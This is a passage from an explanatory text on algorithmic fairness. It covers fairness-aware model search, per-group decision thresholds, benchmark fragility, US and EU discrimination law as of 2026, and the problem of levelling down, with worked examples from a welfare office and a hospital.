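Their own method builds on Hyperband, an existing search algorithm that stops weak candidates early. In one round, Hyperband trains 81 configurations on 1.2% of the data, then the best 27 on 3.7%, nine on 11%, three on 33% and one on all of it. Each stage takes about as much compute as training one model on the full data, so the search examines 81 configurations with the compute of about five full training runs. Because a configuration that does poorly on little data may do well on more, Hyperband also runs rounds with fewer candidates and more data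 for each.

Ordinary Hyperband ranks candidates by performance. Cruz and colleagues rank them by

α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

and can reset α at every stage to 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5. If fairness has averaged 0.3 so far and performance 0.6, α falls to 0.35 and the search gives fairness more weight.

Early stopping relies on candidates keeping roughly the same ranking as they train on more data, which is riskier for small groups. If a minority has 1,000 members in the training data, the first stage includes about 12 of them, and settings that would eventually work well for the minority may be eliminated before the model has trained on enough examples.

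### What a 111% gain in fairness means

Cruz and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested their methods on more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts. Selection meant refusal on suspicion of fraud. They measured performance as the share of fraudulent applications caught, with a limit of 5% on the overall false positive rate. Fairness was the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so 1 meant equality. Averaged over 15 runs, the test results were:

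| Search method | Fraud caught, performance only | Fraud caught, with fairness | Fairness ratio, performance only | Fairness ratio, with fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, α set automatically | 68.4% | 64.0% | 0.352 | 0.742 |
| Bayesian search, α = 0.5 | 68.5% | 59.2% | 0.337 | 0.800 |
| Random search, α = 0.5 | 68.1% | 62.6% | 0.450 | 0.686 |

The paper's main result is a 111% improvement in fairness with a 6% loss of performance. The 111% is the relative rise in the ratio from 0.352 to 0.742. Legitimate applicants in the worst-treated age group had been about 2.8 times as likely to be refused as those in the best-treated group, and this fell to about 1.3 times. The 6% is the relative fall in fraud caught, with the bank missing 44 more of every 1,000 fraudulent applications.

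The fairer model approved 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. If both models used the full 5% allowance for false positives, it also refused 411 more legitimate younger applicants a month.

The 111% comes from the bank's data alone, although the abstract also mentions three public data sets. On those, the same method raised the fairness ratio by 147% for school projects seeking donations, 76% for COMPAS and 68% for Adult. These percentages depend heavily on the starting ratio, because a ratio of 0.35 has far more room to rise than one of 0.54. The loss in predictive performance also varied. On Adult, precision fell from 99.0% to 91.6%.

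The researchers also added exponentiated gradient to the bank search. Only one of its models reached the frontier, and the search always chose ordinary boosted trees, which build many small decision trees that correct one another. The comparison put exponentiated gradient at a disadvantage by limiting it to single decision trees. But it shows that a weak learner with a fairness constraint can do worse on both fairness and performance than a stronger learner without one.

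### Searching for a whole frontier

Optimizing a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness steers the search towards one compromise, while multi-objective search keeps the two scores separate and returns many models on the frontier. *FairRF* (D'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of genetic algorithm that Saini and colleagues applied to sample weights. It starts with 50 random configurations of a random forest and runs for 25 generations, which takes about ten minutes on a machine with 32 processors.

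Each configuration also specifies how many values of the protected attribute to flip in the training data, such as recording some women as men. Flipping half of them makes the attribute useless for prediction. Flipping all of them makes the model learn each group's patterns under the other group's label, so it applies the wrong patterns to real applicants, whose records are not flipped. The method therefore uses the protected attribute in decisions, which ordinary hyperparameter search can avoid.

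In seven of eight combinations of data set and protected attribute, the method had a smaller gap in selection rates than any tuned model without a fairness correction. Accuracy often improved, but precision and recall generally fell. Results against specialised corrections were mixed. Reweighting a logistic regression gave the best compromises between selection rates and predictive performance, while adjusting a random forest's decisions after training worked best on a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

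D'Aloisio and colleagues say in one passage that the scores guiding the search come from validation data, and in another that they come from test data. If the search used test data, the published results are too favourable.

### Why published rankings are fragile

Researchers who propose a new correction usually compare it with older ones, and the result can depend on the hyperparameters they give each method. An earlier benchmark by Han and colleagues used a single hyperparameter setting and concluded that the best balance of accuracy and fairness came from HSIC, a penalty based on how strongly a model's output depends on the protected attribute.

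Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark's seven training methods with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step), network designs and random starting points. HSIC no longer stood out on the Adult data, where at least two other methods matched it once each had suitable settings, or on a small German credit data set, where all seven were competitive. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had looked unimpressive gave good fairness scores.

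HSIC also did worse on small data sets. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, and batches were small for the small data sets. Han and colleagues had averaged results over mostly large data sets, which hid this weakness.

A ranking based on one setting therefore mixes the quality of a method with how well that setting suits it. Before relying on a claim that a new method is better, a developer should check whether the other methods were tuned as extensively. Ganesh and colleagues compared each method's best runs, though, which favours methods whose results vary a lot, and a developer who can do only ten runs may still see large differences between methods. Training speed also matters because it affects how many runs a developer can do. On one large census data set, HSIC took about 10 minutes to train, while a simple penalty on the gap in selection rates took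 under 7, about as long as ordinary training.

The 2026 FairRF results are consistent with this, since the best method changed with the fairness measure. They are not a replication, because most of the methods were different.

### How a search can mislead

Trying many models makes it likely that one will look fair by chance. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true gap of 15 points in true positive rates. With 400 overpaid people in A and 200 in B, each measured gap has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 5 points, and the developer would pick that model believing that tuning had cut the gap by two-thirds. In practice, the models share some of the error because they are evaluated on the same validation records, so the smallest measured gap would typically be closer to 15 points.

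The results of Cruz and colleagues show signs of this effect. The table gives the fairness ratios of the models their search selected, first on the validation data used to choose them and then on new data:

| Data set | Chosen for performance and fairness | Chosen for performance only |
|---|---|---|
| School projects | 0.982 → 0.865 | 0.287 → 0.350 |
| COMPAS | 0.958 → 0.900 | 0.454 → 0.512 |
| Adult | 0.947 → 0.909 | 0.535 → 0.541 |
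| Bank fraud | 0.681 → 0.742 | 0.323 → 0.352 |

On the three public data sets, fairness fell on new data only when the search had selected for it. The most likely explanation is that the selected models scored well in validation partly by luck, and a ratio close to 1 also has little room to rise. The bank data set, which is at least ten times larger than the others, shows no such fall. The models selected for fairness were still much fairer than the alternatives on new data, but the gains were smaller than the validation results suggested.

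Choosing the measure after seeing the results does similar damage. The welfare office's original model passes a four-fifths test on true positive rates (60% against 75%) and on precision, but fails it on false positive rates (10% against 20%). With dozens of models and several measures, some combination will nearly always pass. Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers can misrepresent a system's fairness this way, deliberately or not. Recording the measure, search space and selection rule before the search begins prevents this only if the developer also reports every configuration. Retraining the chosen model from several random starting points shows whether its small gap was due to chance in one run.

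### Less discriminatory models in US lending and employment

The existence of many equally accurate models matters in US law because of the disparate impact doctrine. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In an employment case, applicants first show that a practice, such as a hiring test, selects one group much less often. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less harm to the group.

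Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can look for one by comparing models as above, with the gap in selection rates as the second score. This avoids setting different cut-offs by race or sex, which US employment law forbids. A lender can do the same with approval rates, though it often has to estimate applicants' race from proxies. The frontier shows how much performance each alternative loses, but a court would have to decide whether catching 64.0% of fraud instead of 68.4% still meets a bank's needs.

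The legal position in December 2026 depends on the field:

| Field | Status of disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|
| Employment | The Supreme Court accepted them in 1971 |
| Age discrimination in employment | The Supreme Court allowed them in 2005 |
| Housing, including home loans | The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 |
| Other credit | The Supreme Court has not ruled, and the federal regulator now rejects them |

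The change in credit came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed an "effects test" that had been in the regulations since 1977 and added a statement that the Act does not recognise one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

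The dispute is over the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this refers to motive, and that the Act has nothing like the housing law's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to effects. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the housing law with no such phrase. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring exemption in the housing law would be pointless without disparate-impact claims, and that a committee report cannot override the text of a statute. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the Act allows these claims and two that have assumed so without deciding, but it considers their reasoning thin.

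The CFPB also fears that liability for effects leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, as a search for less discriminatory models plainly does. Opponents say that intent is especially hard to prove with automated credit models. They have a strong case on that point, because a lender that tunes only for accuracy can produce a large gap without intending it or even measuring it.

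*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the new rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's suit as the second against the rule.

Federal enforcement has retreated more widely. An executive order of April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Neither step repeals a statute or overturns a Supreme Court decision. Private plaintiffs can still bring employment and housing cases, and some states have their own disparate-impact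 laws. A bank that uses the same model for mortgages and credit cards therefore still has a legal reason to look for a less discriminatory one.

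## Setting decision thresholds for each group

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the score that triggers a decision. Giving each group its own threshold is the most direct way to close a gap in error rates. But it openly treats people with the same score differently, so it is more likely than the other corrections to conflict with discrimination law.

### How a threshold moves a group along its ROC curve

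Lowering a threshold raises the true and false positive rates together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, and the area under it is the AUC. The curve runs from (0%, 0%), where the office flags nobody, to (100%, 100%), where it flags everybody. It rises more steeply at the start if the scores separate the two kinds of people well.

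Each group has its own ROC curve. At the welfare office, where a flag leads to an investigation, the shared threshold flags 20% of innocent people and 75% of overpaid people in group A, compared with 10% and 60% in group B. Suppose the next lower threshold would flag 30% of innocent people and 90% of overpaid people in group B. Moving to it would catch 60 more overpaid people but lead to investigations of 160 more innocent people. That is nearly three innocent people for each additional overpayment found, compared with two for every three overpayments at the original threshold.

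Equalising a single rate requires only one threshold per group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites proofs that the best rule always takes this form under demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates. Under equal precision, the best rule can set a maximum score for a group instead of a minimum.

### Equalized odds and the random choice

Equalized odds is harder to meet because two rates have to match and a threshold moves both at once. Group A sits at (20%, 75%), and neither of B's thresholds gives that pair. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing between two thresholds at random. If the office tosses a coin for each member of B to decide which threshold applies, B's rates are the averages of the two:

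| Threshold in B | Overpaid people flagged | Innocent people flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% | 10% |
| Lower | 180 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 90% | 30% |
| Even random mix | 150 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 75% | 20% |

The coin flip decides the outcome only for the 220 people whose scores lie between the two thresholds. On average, the office investigates 110 of them, of whom 30 were overpaid and 80 were not.

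Both groups now have the same error rates, but twice as many members of B are wrongly investigated (160, up from 80), and nobody in A is better off. Overall accuracy falls from 81% to 78.5%, and the office needs 730 investigations instead of 620. If it can still carry out only 620, it could drop 15% of the flags in each group at random, but it would then find about 382 overpayments, compared with 420 before the correction. Raising both groups' thresholds instead would probably miss fewer overpayments.

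For any number of groups, the general method is:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve from records that include the score, the group and the true outcome.
2. Fill in the area under each curve. Random mixes of thresholds can reach any point there above the diagonal, which represents guessing.
3. Keep only the area that all the groups share. Its upper edge is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate.
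4. On that edge, choose the point with the lowest total cost of false positives and false negatives.
5. For each group, find the one threshold, or the mix of two, that gives this point.

Because of the third step, finer scores do not remove the need for randomization. Even if B had a threshold with a false positive rate of exactly 20%, its true positive rate there might be 80%, higher than A's. The office would then have to make its decisions about B less accurate to match A. Every group ends up with decisions no better than those for the group whose scores are least informative.

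The method can also correct a supplier's yes-or-no answers, but with worse results. If the office has only the original flags, the best point A and B can share is about (17%, 63%). To reach it, the office would ignore a random 16% of the flags in A and investigate 60 randomly chosen unflagged members of B, 54 of them innocent.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how several rules for setting thresholds would affect a lender's profit. Selected applicants received loans, and the lender made money on people with at least an 82% chance of repaying. The lender would earn the most by setting each racial group's threshold purely for profit.

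| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would also have repaid. Equal opportunity removed that gap by giving each group its own fixed threshold, without randomizing any decisions. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the lender could no longer use its better information about white applicants. It also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

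### The Cruz and Hardt study

Because the threshold method is simple, many researchers assumed they could improve on it by changing the data or the training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested that assumption with 11,000 models. Hardt co-invented the threshold method, so the test is not neutral, but the code and detailed results are public.

The study covers 11 scenarios on six data sets. Five data sets come from a US census survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. They are used to predict income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these five tasks once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth data set, on the use of medical services, has about 49,000 records and three racial groups.

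In every scenario they trained 50 models, with different hyperparameters, for each of 20 methods:

| Kind of method | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression | 4 |
| The same four learners, each with one of two methods that change the data | 8 |
| Exponentiated gradient with each of the four learners | 4 |
| Its grid-search version with three of them | 3 |
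| Boosted trees with a built-in fairness constraint | 1 |

According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two faults. They often required thresholds to make groups exactly equal while allowing other methods to leave a gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. The comparisons also started from different models, so it was unclear whether a new method did better because of its correction or because its model produced better scores.

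"Unprocessing" addresses the second fault by resetting the group thresholds of a model trained for fairness to minimise errors, with no limit on the gap between groups. Suppose a fair model has 79% accuracy and a gap of 3 points, while an ordinary model has 81% and a gap of 15. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 80%, its scores are less accurate than the ordinary model's. Cruz and Hardt hypothesised that the ordinary model, with thresholds set to leave a gap of 3 points, would then match or beat the fair model's 79%.

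"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" (Cruz and Hardt, 2024) reset the thresholds of all 1,000 models in each scenario to maximize accuracy without any fairness constraint. It then picked the most accurate model on validation data and set that model's group thresholds for a range of permitted gaps between the groups' error rates. On new data, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

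In three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from training boosted trees with a fairness method. Such methods can produce better scores, perhaps because some of them use far more computing time. Exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

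Some of the 11 scenarios are less informative than others. With two racial groups, the uncorrected models for moving house and employment had gaps below 1 point, which left almost nothing to correct. On the medical data, the confidence intervals were wide. The study also measured only accuracy and gaps in error rates, so it did not penalize thresholds for using each person's group in the decision.

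### Why good scores matter

Hardt and colleagues had already proved the theoretical reason for this result. If a score equals the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, including their group, then no other method can satisfy equalized odds with a lower expected loss than thresholds on that score. For an imperfect score, they proved that

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 · d

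For each group, outcome and threshold, the imperfect and ideal scores may place different shares of people above the threshold. The largest difference between these shares is d. If d is 0.01, thresholds can add at most 2.8 percentage points to the error rate. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees come close to the ideal score on large tables of records.

The guarantee fails if training discards information needed for the correction. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two groups and one yes-or-no feature. Suppose a person's group matches the outcome 90% of the time and the feature matches it 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model trained only to make the fewest mistakes uses the group and ignores the feature, for an error rate of 10%. Its output then contains only the person's group, so the only way to equalise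 the error rates is to treat everybody alike, which raises the error rate to 50%. Predicting from the feature alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 20%.

A model that estimated probabilities from both inputs would have avoided this, because its scores would also vary with the feature. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a model that estimates probabilities can still fail if the developer restricts it too tightly, for instance to a single input. They recommend including fairness in training and then correcting the trained model with fresh data.

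Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in any of their scenarios, but they tested only tabular data. Their findings may not hold for images or text, or for small data sets whose scores are further from the ideal.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find that adjustments after training are competitive with other methods. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a correction that a developer adds to an existing model's predictions. On three standard data sets, it gave nearly the same trade-offs as adversarial debiasing. *Where to Intervene?* tested methods on artificial data generated to protect privacy and found adjustments after training more reliable than reweighting or fair training. Reject-option classification, which changes decisions only for people whose scores are close to the threshold, was the most consistent,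 while Pleiss and colleagues' method for keeping scores calibrated was the least predictable.

These findings are evidence against Ferrara's general statement that changing the training objective typically gives the best trade-off. Combining fair training with a later correction may not help either. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models with both generally performed between models with only one.

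The least favourable results come from *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), which applied the threshold tool in the Fairlearn software library to data from seven sources. When the aim was demographic parity, the tool narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups in only 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points.

Four of the five failures depended on tiny groups. The measured gap was the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, and the COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool succeeded in 13 of 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest that had memorised its training records. Thresholds chosen on those same records widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, but thresholds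 chosen on held-out records cut it to less than 1 point.

When the gap started below 5 points, the tool widened it in three cases out of four. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before applying any correction.

A consumer-loan example shows why an office should check the rates themselves as well as their ratio. The model predicted default, so being flagged was a burden. It flagged under 4% of borrowers overall, when the true default rate was 20%, and it flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest. The tool brought that ratio to 0.97, but by flagging about 40% of borrowers in every income group. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the fairness correction, because the tool also switched to a goal that gives equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and among repayers.

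### Objections to group thresholds

Setting thresholds by group requires the office to know each person's group when it decides, which reweighting and fair training do not. Many offices do not record ethnicity, and some people will decline to state it. *CAFP* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no group labels at the time of decision. It queries the model twice for each person and averages the predictions, so the protected attribute no longer changes the result directly. But proxies such as postcode can still influence the score, and averaging does not by itself make error rates equal across groups.

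The moral objection is that people with the same score are treated differently. Of the 220 members of B between the two thresholds, 60 (27%) were overpaid. If the scores are calibrated, a member of A with a 35% chance of having been overpaid is not investigated, while a member of B with a 27% chance has a 50% chance of being investigated.

Hardt and colleagues reply that a shared threshold also treats people unequally, because the model's uncertainty about a group harms innocent people in it. Their method moves this "burden of uncertainty" to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. The argument is good when applied to a lender, which loses money on the extra loans it grants, but much weaker when applied to the welfare office. The office pays for more investigations, but 80 more innocent members of B have to go through them.

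Statistics alone may not show whether separate thresholds remove discrimination or introduce it. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical data on groups, scores and outcomes. In one, the score combines a relevant record, such as driving history, with the person's group, and the correction removes the group. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment, and the correction adds an adjustment for group. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate further, and advise using separate thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

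Random choice is as hard to defend to the person affected here as it is with exponentiated gradient. A lottery can be fair when everyone in a similar position takes part, but here only members of B do. An office that did not record its draws also could not reproduce its own decisions. Narla got different results from identical runs until fixing the software's random seed.

The office can often avoid random choice. Equal opportunity does not require it if the scores are fine-grained enough, and equalized odds may not require it if a small gap between groups is allowed. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points made random choice unnecessary.

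### When separate thresholds are unlawful

Under US law, an organisation commits disparate treatment when it treats someone differently because of a protected attribute. Unlike disparate impact, disparate treatment concerns the rule itself and not only its results. Wanting to help a disadvantaged group is not a general defence.

The 1991 ban on different cut-off scores is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and also covers colour, religion and national origin. It applies to employment-related tests, which very probably include hiring models that score applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions, so a lender that sets a higher threshold for one race risks a claim. The CFPB's 2026 rule against claims based on effects alone does not protect a lender that openly sets thresholds by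 race.

US public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts uphold a racial classification only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and in 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A welfare office that set thresholds by race would be unlikely to pass that test. The standard for classifications by sex is somewhat less strict.

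The corresponding term in EU law is direct discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. The directive applies to employment, social security, health care, and goods and services, but does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. If A and B were ethnic groups, an innocent member of B could complain that the office would have taken no action against a member of A with the same score. The office would have a better answer if its scores overstated the risk for A, because members of A and B with the same score would then not be in comparable situations.

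The directive allows positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity. The Court of Justice has set limits on a similar exception for women in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. A fixed threshold for each group is more like the preference rejected in *Kalanke*, although neither case involved risk scores. Positive action would be especially hard to argue in the welfare example, where the correction harms group B without helping group A.

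The legal rules also depend on the protected attribute. EU employment law allows different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Sex is more strictly protected in insurance, where a 2011 judgment of the Court of Justice ended separate prices for men and women, even where their average claims differ.

### Sensitive data for bias correction in the EU

Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, while sex, age and nationality are ordinary personal data. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories to correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*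 identifies the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that it took effect three days later.

The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. In these cases, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for such bias.

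In every case, an organisation may use special categories of data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026.

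An office can meet these conditions more easily if it uses ethnicity data to test a model or choose weights and then deletes the data. The conditions are harder to meet with separate thresholds, which require each new claimant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. An office could argue that each decision is a new correction, but the duty to delete the data suggests that the correction must end at some point. Article 4a also covers only the use of data and creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination, so an office might lawfully use ethnicity data to find a gap between groups and still be unable to close it with separate thresholds.

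A European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to give more detailed guidance. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists the draft with a date of November 2026. National members then comment and vote on a draft in an enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the final vote when the enquiry result is positive, with any comments held over for the next version. Even on that faster route, a draft dated November would not be a finished standard by December 2026. A technical specification on treating unwanted bias, numbered 12791, has existed since 2024, according to *Standardised bias?*

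According to DIN's summary, the new standard will cover how to assess and treat bias, including bias that a system's providers and users have themselves specified as unwanted. An office may therefore still have to decide which gap to close.

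## Who gains and who loses when a gap is closed

Very different changes can bring the gap between two groups to zero. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose which patients to scan for cancer, so selection helps people who have the disease. Each of two groups includes 1,000 patients with cancer. The model finds 90% of the cancers in one group and 70% in the other. The hospital could equalise these rates in several ways:

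| | Found in better-served group | Found in worse-served group | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90% | 70% | 400 |
| Worse-served group gains | 90% | 90% | 200 |
| One group gains, the other loses | 80% | 80% | 400 |
| Better-served group loses, nobody gains | 70% | 70% | 600 |
| Both groups lose | 60% | 60% | 800 |

All four corrections leave a gap of zero, so a hospital that reports only the gap cannot tell them apart. Equalising at 70% is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting the other group. It misses 200 more cancers. Raising the worse-served group to 90% is levelling up.

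Equalising at 80% is a transfer from one group to the other only if the hospital has a fixed number of scans. Otherwise, the hospital can find 100 more cancers in one group without missing 100 in the other.

### Why equalising hurts the better-served group

Equal opportunity requires two groups to have the same true positive rate but does not specify what that rate should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and that choice sets the rate. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) attribute levelling down to this practice. Changing decisions about people close to the threshold reduces accuracy least, and both groups include such people, so the most accurate way to close the gap can lower the higher rate as well as raise the lower one.

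Suppose the hospital scans everyone whose risk is above 50%, and these patients are the closest to that threshold:

| Patients | Number | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Better-served group, scanned, 60% risk | 200 | 120 |
| Worse-served group, not scanned, 40% risk | 250 | 100 |
| Worse-served group, not scanned, 20% risk | 500 | 100 |

All other scanned patients have a risk of at least 80%. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to cancel the 200 scans in the first row and scan 200 of the patients in the second, which makes both rates 78%. The model makes only 80 more mistakes in total, but the hospital misses 40 more cancers.

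Levelling up to 90% would find 200 more cancers but require 750 more scans, 550 of them on healthy people. Total mistakes would rise by 350, since there would be 550 more unnecessary scans and 200 fewer missed cancers. Accuracy gives an unnecessary scan the same weight as a missed cancer, so a method that maximises accuracy would result in 78% rather than 90%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in the introductory example for the Fairlearn software, which uses exponentiated gradient. Under each of the three fairness criteria they tried, the worse-served group's rate rose and the better-served group's fell. Adversarial debiasing on the Adult data came much closer to pure levelling down, because it narrowed the gap almost entirely by making results worse for men.

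### When every group loses

The first strong evidence that a correction can harm the group it is meant to help came from research on image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods narrowed gaps by making results worse across groups, with the largest losses in the best-served group. Many of the methods also made results worse for the most disadvantaged group.

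The explanation is model capacity, the complexity of the patterns a model can fit. A large neural network can classify every training image correctly, so its error rates on the training data are zero in both groups. A penalty on the gap between those rates then has no effect, even if the network makes many more mistakes about new people from one group. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that none of the published methods examined in the 2022 study used held-out data to measure error rates. They think the gaps probably shrank because the models became worse overall.

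Zietlow and colleagues also proposed an adaptive form of data augmentation, which expands the training set with artificial examples. It was the only method they tested that improved results for the disadvantaged groups.

### Whether levelling down can be justified

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake, even when it benefits nobody. On this view, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Few philosophers think equality is all that matters. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. All three groups have reason to reject a correction that causes 200 more cancers to be missed and helps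 nobody.

Levelling down can also insult the group that asked for equal treatment. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

Even so, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down may be justified in some situations, such as when it removes an entrenched advantage. US colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to spend that much on every team, so equal funding may mean cutting some men's budgets.

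Levelling down can also be a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly make a model worse for the majority, so that a company could not sell it until it worked well for everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that these arguments often apply to machine learning, where developers seldom explain why a loss is necessary or even measure it. The protest argument is more plausible before a model goes into use. Once a hospital relies on the model, the protest would harm patients whose cancer goes undetected. The comparison with college sports is stronger, but it applies only when the budget is limited.

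### Minimum rates for every group

The alternative that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is a minimum rate constraint. Instead of requiring equal rates, the developer looks for the model with the smallest loss for which

rate in group g ≥ m, for every group g

where m is the lowest acceptable rate. When selection is a burden, the equivalent is a maximum, such as a limit on each group's false positive rate. Making the better-served group worse off does not help to meet either requirement.

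To meet a minimum true positive rate of 80%, the hospital would have to scan 250 more patients, those in the worse-served group with a 40% risk. The number of missed cancers would fall from 400 to 300. The model would make 50 more mistakes, compared with 80 more if the rates were equalised at 78%. But the better-served group's rate would stay at 90%, leaving a gap of 10 percentage points.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult data by gradually raising the minimum selection rate. At first only women's selection rate rose. Once it matched men's, both rose together. For any permitted gap, they could find a minimum rate that kept the gap within the limit, but accuracy was usually lower than with a standard fairness constraint. These results are on training data, so they illustrate how the method works but do not establish how well it would work on new people.

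Someone still has to choose the minimum true positive rate. A hospital could easily abuse a requirement on that rate alone by scanning everybody, which would find every cancer but lead to a great many unnecessary scans. To prevent this, the hospital must also limit false positives or total cost. Because the method sets a separate threshold for each group, it raises the same legal problems as other group thresholds.

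### What eight methods did to tabular data

Results on tabular data look less bleak than those on images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight correction methods to 32 tasks, which combined four kinds of model with data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. In every task they treated selection as a benefit. They ran each of the 256 pairs of method and task 20 times and counted statistically significant changes:

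| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 7.4% | 40.6% | 52.0% |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 64.1% | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 7.4% | 41.8% | 50.8% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 55.5% | 40.2% | 4.3% |

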